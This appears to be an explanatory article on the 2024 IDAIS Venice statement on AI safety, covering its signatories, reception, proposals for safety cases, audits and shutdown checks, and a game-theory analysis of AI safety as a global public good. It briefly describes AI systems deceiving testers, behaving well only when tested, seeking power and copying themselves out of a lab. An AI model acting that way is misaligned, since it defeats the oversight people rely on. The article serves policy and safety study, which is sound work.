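# The IDAIS Venice statement on AI safety as a global public good

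## What is the Venice statement, who signed it and how was it received?

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, or Venice statement, is a declaration on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. About thirty scientists and policy figures, most of them from China and North America, signed it in Venice in September 2024. It came out of the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series.

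The signatories warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems or use them maliciously, with catastrophic results for all of humanity. They also said that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. They described AI safety as a global public good, roughly one that benefits every country and that no country can easily keep to itself. They proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states, a safety assurance framework that would require developers to show that their most capable models are safe, and independent global research on safety and ways to verify safety claims. The statement is not binding, and no government signed it.

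### Ditchley Park and Beijing

Four professors convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

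The idea in the Venice statement's title had already appeared in the Ditchley statement, which 19 people signed. The English version, printed in full in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called AI safety "a global public good". The Chinese version used a looser phrase, closer to "a common interest of the whole world". The Chinese version of the Venice statement instead used the economists' term for "public good".

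The group released the Ditchley text on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Gardels mistakenly places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park, where the governments met. The scientists had met at Ditchley earlier in October.

Diplomats use the term "track II" for talks like these, between well-connected people who do not speak for their governments. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research about track II diplomacy to advise organisers of such events, and Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The case for these talks had grown by the following summer, as relations between states worsened. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), published two months before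 the Venice meeting, argued that direct talks between scientists could make the subject somewhat less political.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, another Turing Award winner, joined, and on the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads. Here the group produced its best-known work, a list of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

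- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Unless people have expressly approved it and are helping, no system should be able to make copies of itself or upgrade itself. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
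- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because a regulator who cannot trust a model's test results cannot tell whether the model has crossed them. "Unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" would each need a measurable definition before anyone could enforce the lines that use them. The Beijing signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues. The Venice statement added no new lines. It focused on how to enforce the existing ones, and concedes that scientists still needed to agree further on what the red lines should be.

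Philanthropy funded all this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund records a $500,000 gift for IDAIS in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513, according to Good Ventures, the foundation it advised. Both donors supported the organisation or the series in general, not necessarily the Venice meeting. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

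### The meeting in Venice

The Safe AI Forum hosted the third dialogue with the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the institute's house in Venice. The forum was then a project of FAR.AI, which gave it legal and administrative support. It later became a separate non-profit, and FAR.AI announced that the separation was complete in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

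The IDAIS page dates the event 5 to 8 September, while FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 to 8 September. Both describe a three-day event, which fits the later start better. Perhaps the 5th was for arrivals.

The scientists spent the opening day discussing early-warning thresholds (levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line), AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. They drafted the statement from these discussions before the policy people arrived, then presented it to them. The new arrivals included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI. All three signed. FAR.AI's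 announcement refers to "former heads of state" in the plural, but Robinson is the only one anyone has named.

Several of the best-connected Chinese participants took part remotely. They were Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who directs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese-language account from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

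Governments had already held two summits on AI safety. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. Britain and the United States had set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced systems and work on safety research and standards. Japan and Singapore had followed. China had no national institute yet, but the city of Beijing opened its own, headed by Zeng, on 3 September, days before the Venice meeting.

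The signatories credited the summits with the founding of the institutes and called these efforts "laudable", but they asked for much more. The institutes had not yet met as a network. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a briefing from the security centre that Fu founded, previews their first such meeting, which the United States hosted that November.

### Who signed, and who did not

IDAIS marks 33 people as Venice signatories. Sorted by where they work, which is not always where they come from, they look like this:

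| Base | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 12 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, He Tianxing (Tsinghua); Tang Jie (Tsinghua and Zhipu AI); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| United States | 8 | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song (Berkeley); Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins); Sam Bowman (Anthropic and New York University); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Dan Baer (Carnegie Endowment); Dawn Nakagawa (Berggruen Institute); Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
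| Canada | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Benjamin Prud'homme (Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal); Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto) |
| Europe | 4 | Mary Robinson; Robert Trager (Oxford); Sebastian Hallensleben (European standards committee); Chen Xin (ETH Zurich) |
| Singapore | 2 | Kwok-Yan Lam (Singapore's AI safety institute); Ong Chen Hui (the government's media and technology regulator) |
| Safe AI Forum staff | 4 | Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Isabella Duan, Saad Siddiqui |

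The exact number of signatories is uncertain. Some counts give 31, leaving out Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song. 33 seems more likely, since Zhang convened the meeting and it would be odd if he had not signed. However, the organisers' tags contain at least one discrepancy, as they mark McGurk as a signatory of the 2023 Ditchley text, but the list CHAI published at the time does not include him.

More than a third of the signatories work in mainland China, and they include influential people there. Yao trained some of the country's most successful technology founders. Fu and Xue are well known in Chinese foreign policy and AI governance. Wang directs the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the country's main non-profit AI labs, and Zhang HongJiang was its founding chairman. The number and standing of these signatories are the list's main strength, since many Western open letters on AI risk have only a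 token Chinese name or two.

The signatories are also a fairly closed group. By the organisers' tags, 19 of the 33 had signed at least one of the two earlier statements. Six work for the bodies that ran or hosted the event: the four Safe AI Forum staff, Gleave of FAR.AI and Nakagawa, the Berggruen Institute's president. The other 27 still make a serious list, but the "consensus" is among people who had largely agreed already.

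Two signatories worked for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Bowman was a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang was chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up. The list gives their employers as affiliations, which does not mean that either company endorsed the text. More people from Chinese industry had signed in Beijing six months earlier. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, both signed there but not in Venice.

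None of the signatories came from OpenAI, Google or Meta (Hinton had left Google after a decade there), or from the American or British safety institutes, then the two best-established bodies of their kind. These absences matter more than they would for a general appeal, because the signatories wanted developers to prove the safety of their models to national authorities, and most of the leading Western developers and both of those governments had no one there to agree to it. Singapore, a small state on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, was the only one whose own AI safety officials signed. Lam ran its safety institute, and Ong was a senior official at its regulator.

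### Reception

FAR.AI announced the statement on 15 September 2024, and press coverage was immediate but brief. The most prominent piece was Meaghan Tobin's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* (2024), which the New York Times published the next day.

Fortune followed on 17 September with an article that contained several mistakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), *AI could soon be beyond our control*, said the scientists wanted governments to treat AI as a global public good. They had said this of AI *safety*, which is very different, because a government can see AI as a weapon or a source of profit and still want everyone to know how to keep it under control. The article also placed the Beijing meeting in the previous year, and said the signatories had praised talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, though the statement doesn't mention Geneva.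 Finally, it described developers making pledges, which they could already do on their own, whereas the scientists wanted developers to demonstrate safety to a public authority.

The only substantive criticism came from Futurism, a technology news site, whose writer found the statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. This is fair to the text on its own, since the signatories name loss of control and malicious use but hardly go further. They refer readers to the Beijing red lines, which are more specific about the dangers but not about how a system would come to pose them. The writer still thought the recommendations were probably good.

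Gardels, in Noema, was much warmer. He compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. About thirty scientists attended the first conference, in Nova Scotia in 1957. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other agreements, and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is natural and flattering. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, and is a senior adviser to it, as his author's note discloses.

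He overstates some of his claims. He presents Venice as the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on how to regulate AI, but largely the same people had already signed two consensus statements that contained proposals for regulation. He also contrasts "disinterested scientists" with those who build AI for profit, although the signatories included people from Anthropic and Zhipu. His essay is still useful because it reprints the three proposals at length, in wording that differs in places from the final text. In his version, the proposed research funds should grow to a third of AI research and development, the same share that the group had asked for at Ditchley and in Beijing. The final text says "a significant fraction". Most likely, Noema printed a late draft and somebody in or around the meeting objected to the number.

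Smaller outlets mostly copied the press release. IT-Online, a South African trade site, kept even FAR.AI's misspelling of Johns Hopkins University.

Specialists noted the statement but did not treat it as major news. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, covered it in issue 17 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The editors listed the participating institutions and summarised the three proposals accurately, but offered no assessment. The lack of assessment is weak evidence of their opinion, since they had warned that summaries in that issue would be shorter than usual. Their choice of section is better evidence. They put the statement under expert views, next to another declaration that Bengio had co-sponsored in New York later that month, which suggests they saw it as expert opinion rather than a development in international or domestic governance, topics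 that had their own sections. They also left it out of the issue's five key takeaways, which included China's new AI Safety Governance Framework and a possible second round of talks between Washington and Beijing.

There seems to have been little coverage in Chinese. Tsinghua AIR, whose dean had convened the meeting, published a long account on its website on 18 September with the full statement in both languages, but this was a repost from the organisers' WeChat account. When the series reached Shanghai in July 2025, the news site Huanqiu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025) recapped the earlier dialogues and mentioned the Beijing red lines but not Venice.

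## What does it ask governments and AI developers to do?

The IDAIS Venice statement addresses nearly all of its requests to governments, and most of these would reach developers only through national law. The requests vary in strength. Developers "must" demonstrate to the authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, and states "should" make them run regular tests and let in outside auditors. The strictest rule, which would be close to a licence, is optional. States "could" require independent experts to approve a powerful model before its developer trains it further or releases it.

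### Emergency preparedness

As a first step, each country would set up a domestic AI safety authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its territory. This is a bigger job than an AI safety institute's because it requires the legal power to demand information and give orders, while an institute can do useful work with developers' consent. The signatories wanted governments to fund the institutes properly but did not explain whether an institute could become the authority or would work alongside it.

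An international body would bring the authorities together, and they would commit to model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. The Venice statement gives little detail on what these involve, though the group had been more specific before. In Beijing, as IDAIS records, it asked for registration of both models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. At Ditchley it wanted registration to cover open-source copies too, and said developers should disclose risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave, according to IDAIS (2023). The Venice statement leaves out these details, perhaps because the signatories wanted to give governments room to negotiate.

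The Venice statement also never defines "tripwires". In AI policy the word usually means a capability that obliges a developer to add safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published days after the Venice meeting, used it this way, and Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) later proposed six tripwires. One is the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of a model with that ability might need to prevent users from tricking it into helping and thieves from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Karnofsky looked for capabilities that, without such safeguards, would create a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

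However, the signatories listed tripwires between incident reporting and contingency plans, so they may have meant an event that triggers an emergency response, such as a model caught copying itself to an outside server. The official Chinese translation, posted by Tsinghua AIR, favours the capability reading. It uses "early-warning trigger points" in one place and "early-warning mechanism" in another. A regulator would need to know which reading is right, because a capability tripwire goes off during testing, while an event tripwire goes off after something has gone wrong.

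Over time, the international body could also set verification standards, and states could enforce them on each other by making access to their markets depend on compliance. The Beijing statement was clearer about who would have to comply. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. The Venice statement kept the auditing of regulations (only "eventual auditing" in the version that Gardels printed in Noema), but it did not tie market access to the result or specify whether a country or a single company would lose access. In either case, the penalty would only work if the countries with the largest markets took part.

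The signatories meant these measures as a beginning. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks, but they did not explain how it would work.

### Thresholds and the limits of testing

The evidence required from a developer would depend on whether its model had reached an early-warning threshold, the point at which it may be close to a red line. For the red line against self-replication, for example, the threshold might be the ability to rent a server and install complex software on it without help. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but once a model reached it, the developer would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

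The signatories presented this as a way to harmonise the voluntary policies that companies had already written. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a similar device, an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. Harmonising the policies would be difficult, though, because companies use the same words for different things. Anthropic had a category of "red line" capabilities, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as abilities too risky to release *under the company's current safeguards*, so Anthropic could release them with better safeguards. Among the Beijing red lines, only the one on replication and self-improvement allows an exception, which is human approval.

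Two of the Venice signatories, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, moved towards the conditional view three months later. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), they and their colleagues renamed the early-warning threshold a "yellow line" and plotted it on a chart of capability against safety. Ideally the two rise together, along a 45-degree line. A model enters the red-line region when its capability is far ahead of its safety, whereas in the Venice text capability alone triggers the stricter rules.

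The signatories thought that testing powerful models more would not be enough, because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A short calculation shows how coarse. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent test runs all pass without a dangerous failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications and were tempted to conclude that there never would be any.

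For a model that handles a million requests a day, the rule gives these results:

| Clean test runs | Failure rate still plausible (95% upper bound) | Failures this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | about one every three years |

Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if the runs are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are not. The tests must also resemble real use, but real users include people who search patiently for the one request that works. Finally, the model must behave the same whether or not someone is testing it. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it would pass any number of them.

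Other industries don't rely on testing alone either. According to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. To demonstrate this by flying, a single aircraft would need to spend about 340,000 years in the air without such a failure. Engineers instead argue from the design, by examining how each part can fail and what happens when it does. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

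Testing works much better for weak models than for strong ones. If a model can't do an easy step in building a weapon, it almost certainly can't build the whole weapon, and it doesn't take 300,000 runs to find that out. So it makes sense to ask for light testing of models below the thresholds and something more for models above them.

### What a safety case would have to prove

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and with what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and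 a decision-maker such as a regulator uses it to allow or refuse the next step. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe.

The two published versions of the Venice statement define a safety case differently. In the official text, it is "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In Noema's version, developers would show that their design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". Noema's wording is closer to normal usage, in which a safety case is an argument and numbers are part of the evidence. It also sets a goal for the system itself, while the official text makes success depend on persuading scientists. Scientists disagree widely about AI risk, and the signatories did not explain which ones a developer would have to convince, or how many.

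The word "quantitative" raises another difficulty, because Koessler and colleagues, writing three months before Venice, considered estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle decisions. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates only to help set them. Buhl and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems, and the signatories conceded that the science for controlling such systems did not exist. If a government applied the official definition strictly, no developer could produce an acceptable safety case for a sufficiently powerful model, and the framework would in effect ban such models until the necessary science existed. Some signatories may well have wanted this, but they did not say so explicitly.

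For the most advanced systems, a safety case would also have to cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for mistakes. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that the more capable a system is, the more it matters that a safe organisation runs it.

### Audits, monitoring and shutdown

Independent auditors would check the developer's claims before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. This asks more of developers than letting auditors send questions to a finished model, which would reveal little about how the developer trained it or which warnings it ignored.

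The checks would continue after release, because models interact with users and with each other in ways that no one can fully predict. The statement suggests continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of AI incidents, and reports on where operators have built AI into critical systems. It also calls for automatic run-time checks that would test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold and safely shut the model down if someone uses it outside its approved conditions.

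A developer can realistically shut down a model while it runs the model on its own computers, but shutdown is much less realistic once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then run a copy and remove the checks. The Carnegie Endowment paper makes the same point about training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which people who hold the weights may be able to undo. The Ditchley statement had called for the ability to terminate every copy of a dangerous system. The Venice signatories did not mention open-source models, which is a serious gap in a scheme that relies so heavily on monitoring.

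The statement also makes two smaller proposals. The first would give engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors or lawyers, which could help an employee who objects to a risky release. The second would have countries work towards recognising each other's safety frameworks, so that a developer would not have to prove the same thing from scratch in each one. That may be difficult with safety cases. Their main attraction is that each developer can argue in the way that suits its system, so two regulators could both accept sound arguments and still have no easy way to compare them.

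### Independent research and verification

The third proposal is a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development (a third, in Noema's version). At Ditchley and in Beijing, the group had asked developers and governments to devote a third of their own AI research budgets to safety. In Venice it asked for separate funds instead, so that researchers would not depend on the companies whose claims they check. The statement's summary names governments and philanthropists as the funders, for the sake of independence, but the detailed section adds corporations.

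The funds would pay for basic safety research and for work on verification, meaning methods that let an outsider check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. Governments would first use these methods to confirm developers' test results and check that the safeguards in a safety case are in place. Later, they might use them to check that other states enforce their safety frameworks and honestly declare their large training runs.

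The signatories listed three kinds of tool. Auditors can inspect a company directly. Software can keep an audit trail, a record of what someone did with a model and when. Mechanisms built into AI chips might one day confirm how the owner has used the chips, which would help most where one state will not let another's inspectors into its data centres. The methods would have to protect secrets, because no company or army would accept a check that handed its model to a rival. The signatories wanted researchers from several countries to develop the tools together and try to break them, because a government has little reason to trust a device that only its rival has examined.

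### One model, from registration to incident

Suppose a company in a country that has adopted the whole scheme plans to train a model called Heron. Before training starts, the company registers Heron and declares the training run, because the run will use more computing power than the national limit. Halfway through, tests show that Heron can rent servers and install software on them unaided. It cannot yet copy itself, but it has crossed the early-warning threshold for replication. The national authority tells the company to stop training until independent experts have approved a safety case.

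The company argues that Heron will run only on the company's servers and have no access to its own weights, and that a second system will monitor everything it sends out. Auditors interview the staff, read the logs and repeat some of the tests. They discover that managers ignored an engineer's warning about a flaw in the monitoring system. The company fixes the flaw, the experts approve the case, and Heron finishes training. After a final audit the company releases it, and a neighbouring country accepts the approval as its own.

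Four months later a customer gives Heron control of a large cloud computing account. The safety case was based on the assumption that nobody would do this. A run-time check detects it and shuts that copy down. The company reports the incident to the authority, which records it in a shared database and warns its counterparts abroad. If the copy had already begun to spread, the authorities would have turned to the global contingency plan. The company might have lost its foreign markets if it had hidden the incident.

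Heron's story goes smoothly because it assumes several decisions that the signatories left open. One is who sets the thresholds. The signatories wrote, "We should set early-warning thresholds", without explaining who "we" are. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to set their own. Koessler and colleagues thought it reasonable for companies to start, but saw regulators as the most legitimate judges of how much risk the public should bear.

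The experts in the example also had to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and the Venice text gives no figure. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Scientists can inform the choice of a limit, but it is a political decision that involves weighing a model's benefits against its dangers and deciding what to do when the estimates are poor.

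Most importantly, the authority stepped in while Heron was still in training, but it is unclear whether the signatories meant to require intervention that early. In their summary, they ask for a safety case "prior to deploying" a model, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, repeats this. In the detailed section, developers must answer for systems they "develop or deploy", and expert approval could come before "further training or deployment". The Chinese summary doesn't mention deployment in its request for a safety case, which applies whenever a model's capabilities exceed the thresholds. The earlier Ditchley statement clearly required proof "prior to deployment as well as during training" for the most advanced models.

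The timing matters because a model can cross several of the red lines before its release. It could deceive its testers, copy itself out of the laboratory or help to build a more capable successor while only the company's own staff are using it. A rule that applied only from release would let a developer train such a model and use it internally for months without showing the authorities anything. Buhl and colleagues also took deployment as their main example, though they noted that a safety case could inform the decision to start a training run. Feakins and colleagues criticise this focus on deployment across the field. They write that engineers in established industries begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep it up to date until they take the system out of service.

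## Is AI safety a global public good that rival states can share?

The IDAIS Venice statement describes AI safety as a global public good because everyone benefits from preventing an AI catastrophe, which could spread far beyond the country where it started. It concludes that states should, in IDAIS's words, "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area" and keep it apart from their competition over AI capabilities.

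The first step holds for the catastrophic risks the signatories had in mind, but not for everything people call AI safety. If a bank stops its chatbot from leaking account details, for example, the benefit goes mostly to the bank and its customers. The last step is the weakest. People often fail to provide public goods even when everyone would gain, which is largely why economists study them. So even if AI safety is a public good and states have a reason to cooperate on it, there is reason to doubt that they will.

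### What makes a good public

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard definition of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) as something one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Economists now usually add that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. A stable climate meets both conditions. A satellite network meets only the first, because its owner can cut off people who don't pay. Ocean fish meet only the second, because every fish one boat catches leaves fewer for the rest.

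Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. Suppose *n* states would each gain *b* from safety research that costs *c*. The research is worth doing whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but a state that counts only its own gain will pay only if *b* is greater than *c*. If ten states would each gain 30 from research that costs 100, the total benefit is 300, but no state would fund it alone.

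In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how well AI safety fits the definition. They reviewed the literature, compared four statements that apply the idea to AI, including the Venice statement, and held a workshop in December 2024. Most usefully, they distinguish the outcome of safety work from the resources it needs. A world without AI catastrophes is a public good because nobody could exclude one country from it, but the computers, money and skilled researchers that produce safety are not, because two projects can't use them at once.

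One of the four statements was a Chinese report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released in Shanghai in July 2024, so the idea was already circulating in Chinese policy research two months before the Venice statement.

### AI safety and AI itself

The claim that AI safety is a global public good is easy to confuse with the much broader claim that AI itself is one. Later in September 2024, 21 researchers and policy figures signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at the United Nations in New York. Its third point is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good". Four of the signatories had also signed in Venice: Yoshua Bengio, Benjamin Prud'homme, Zeng Yi and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Mila dates the signing to 22 September, but GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* gives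 Thursday the 26th, which is more specific and probably right.

The heading would be wrong as a description of AI today, because companies charge for access to their best models and the United States restricts exports of the chips needed to train them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to exclude people, but users still need computers to run the model. The text under the heading is more modest, and commits the signatories to AI that benefits humanity, respects human rights and helps with the UN's development goals.

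In slides from September 2025, Bengio made the bigger claim as a proposal, writing that "AGI should be a global public good", where AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argues that the world should manage transformative AI this way because of three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. The two claims can conflict over the first danger, because spreading powerful models widely would make AI more of a public good but could also put them in the hands of people who would use them to cause chaos. Rivals should find the Venice claim easier to accept, because a state can share safety work without giving away its best models.

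### Whose effort counts

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good everyone gets. The examples below are Barrett's, taken from Anomaly's (2009) review of the book.

| Kind of good | Everyone's benefit depends on | Example | Closest part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total of all contributions | Slowing climate change | The general body of published research |
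| Single best effort | The largest contribution | Diverting an asteroid | A breakthrough, such as a way to prove that a model is safe |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating polio | Preventing a catastrophic release |

A shared method for testing models doesn't fit neatly into the table. Blomquist and colleagues treat common assessment standards as an aggregate effort, but these also resemble the global standards that Barrett covers in a separate chapter. One of his examples, according to Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), is coordinating international time. Once most countries keep the same time, no country gains by leaving. Agreement is hard at the beginning because each country would like the others to adopt its own system.

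The weakest-link case gives a state the best reason to help a rival. If a careless Chinese laboratory could cause a catastrophe in America, or the reverse, each government should want the other's laboratories to be good at safety. For now this applies only to the few countries that can build the most powerful models, but the number will grow as training gets cheaper, and developers may move to places with looser rules. AI safety may also depend on more than the weakest participant. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found that "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still help, are common across borders. Vaccines and well-patched software, for example, would limit the damage from some kinds of misuse, though probably not from a system that nobody could control.

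### Will two rivals pay?

Suppose states A and B can each pay 3 for a piece of research that is worth 2 to each of them. If both pay, each receives 4 from the two pieces of research and keeps 1 after costs. In a second situation, each state receives 5, but only if both pay 3. A third situation is the same as the second, except that a state that skips safety while the other pays gains an advantage worth 3. The table shows A's result after costs, and B's is the mirror image.

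| | Research worth 2 to each | Worth 5 each, only if both pay | The same, with an advantage for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A pays | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Only B pays | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first situation, A does better by not paying, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B pays, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither pays and both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Barrett (1999) applied to international public goods. A common fund would help, which is the economic case for the research funds the Venice signatories proposed. But a purely voluntary fund would have the same problem, since each state would prefer the other to fill it. Payments need to be binding, or conditional on the other side's payments.

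The dilemma also depends on how much the research is worth to each state. If it were worth 4 to A, A would pay for it alone and B would benefit for free. A rich country with a large AI industry may well be in this position for some research, so a lack of international funding doesn't mean nobody will do the work.

The second situation is more hopeful. If A expects B to contribute, A should contribute too, and once both do, neither has a reason to stop. But two states that distrust each other can also keep contributing nothing, which leaves both at 0. If A thinks B will contribute with probability *p*, contributing brings A an average of 5*p* − 3, so it makes sense only when *p* is above 60%. Verification can raise *p* by letting each side check what the other is doing.

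Countries have solved problems like these before. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. According to Anomaly, this dealt with both free riding and the fear that others wouldn't take part. The Venice idea of making market access conditional on compliance is similar. But Anomaly also says agreement was much easier because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and there is no comparable substitute for being ahead in AI. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, even climate change may be an easier subject, because AI's impacts are harder to measure and more entangled with national rivalry.

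The third situation adds that rivalry, which breaks the second result. If A is certain that B will pay, A now gets 3 by skipping and only 2 by paying. Trust no longer helps, because A gains most by cheating a rival it can trust to pay. Verification therefore has to deter cheating as well as reassure. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough to cancel its advantage. Cheating then brings an average of 3(1 − *d*), which is less than 2 only when *d* is above one third. If undetected cheating brought 10 instead of 3, inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of cheats.

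Nobody knows how much a country would gain by skipping safety to build superhuman AI first. A government will think the gain is enormous if it expects the first country with such a system to dominate all the others, and much smaller if it expects to lose control of the system. Whether rivals can cooperate therefore depends partly on whether they believe the scientists' warnings about losing control.

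### Secrets, definitions and side effects

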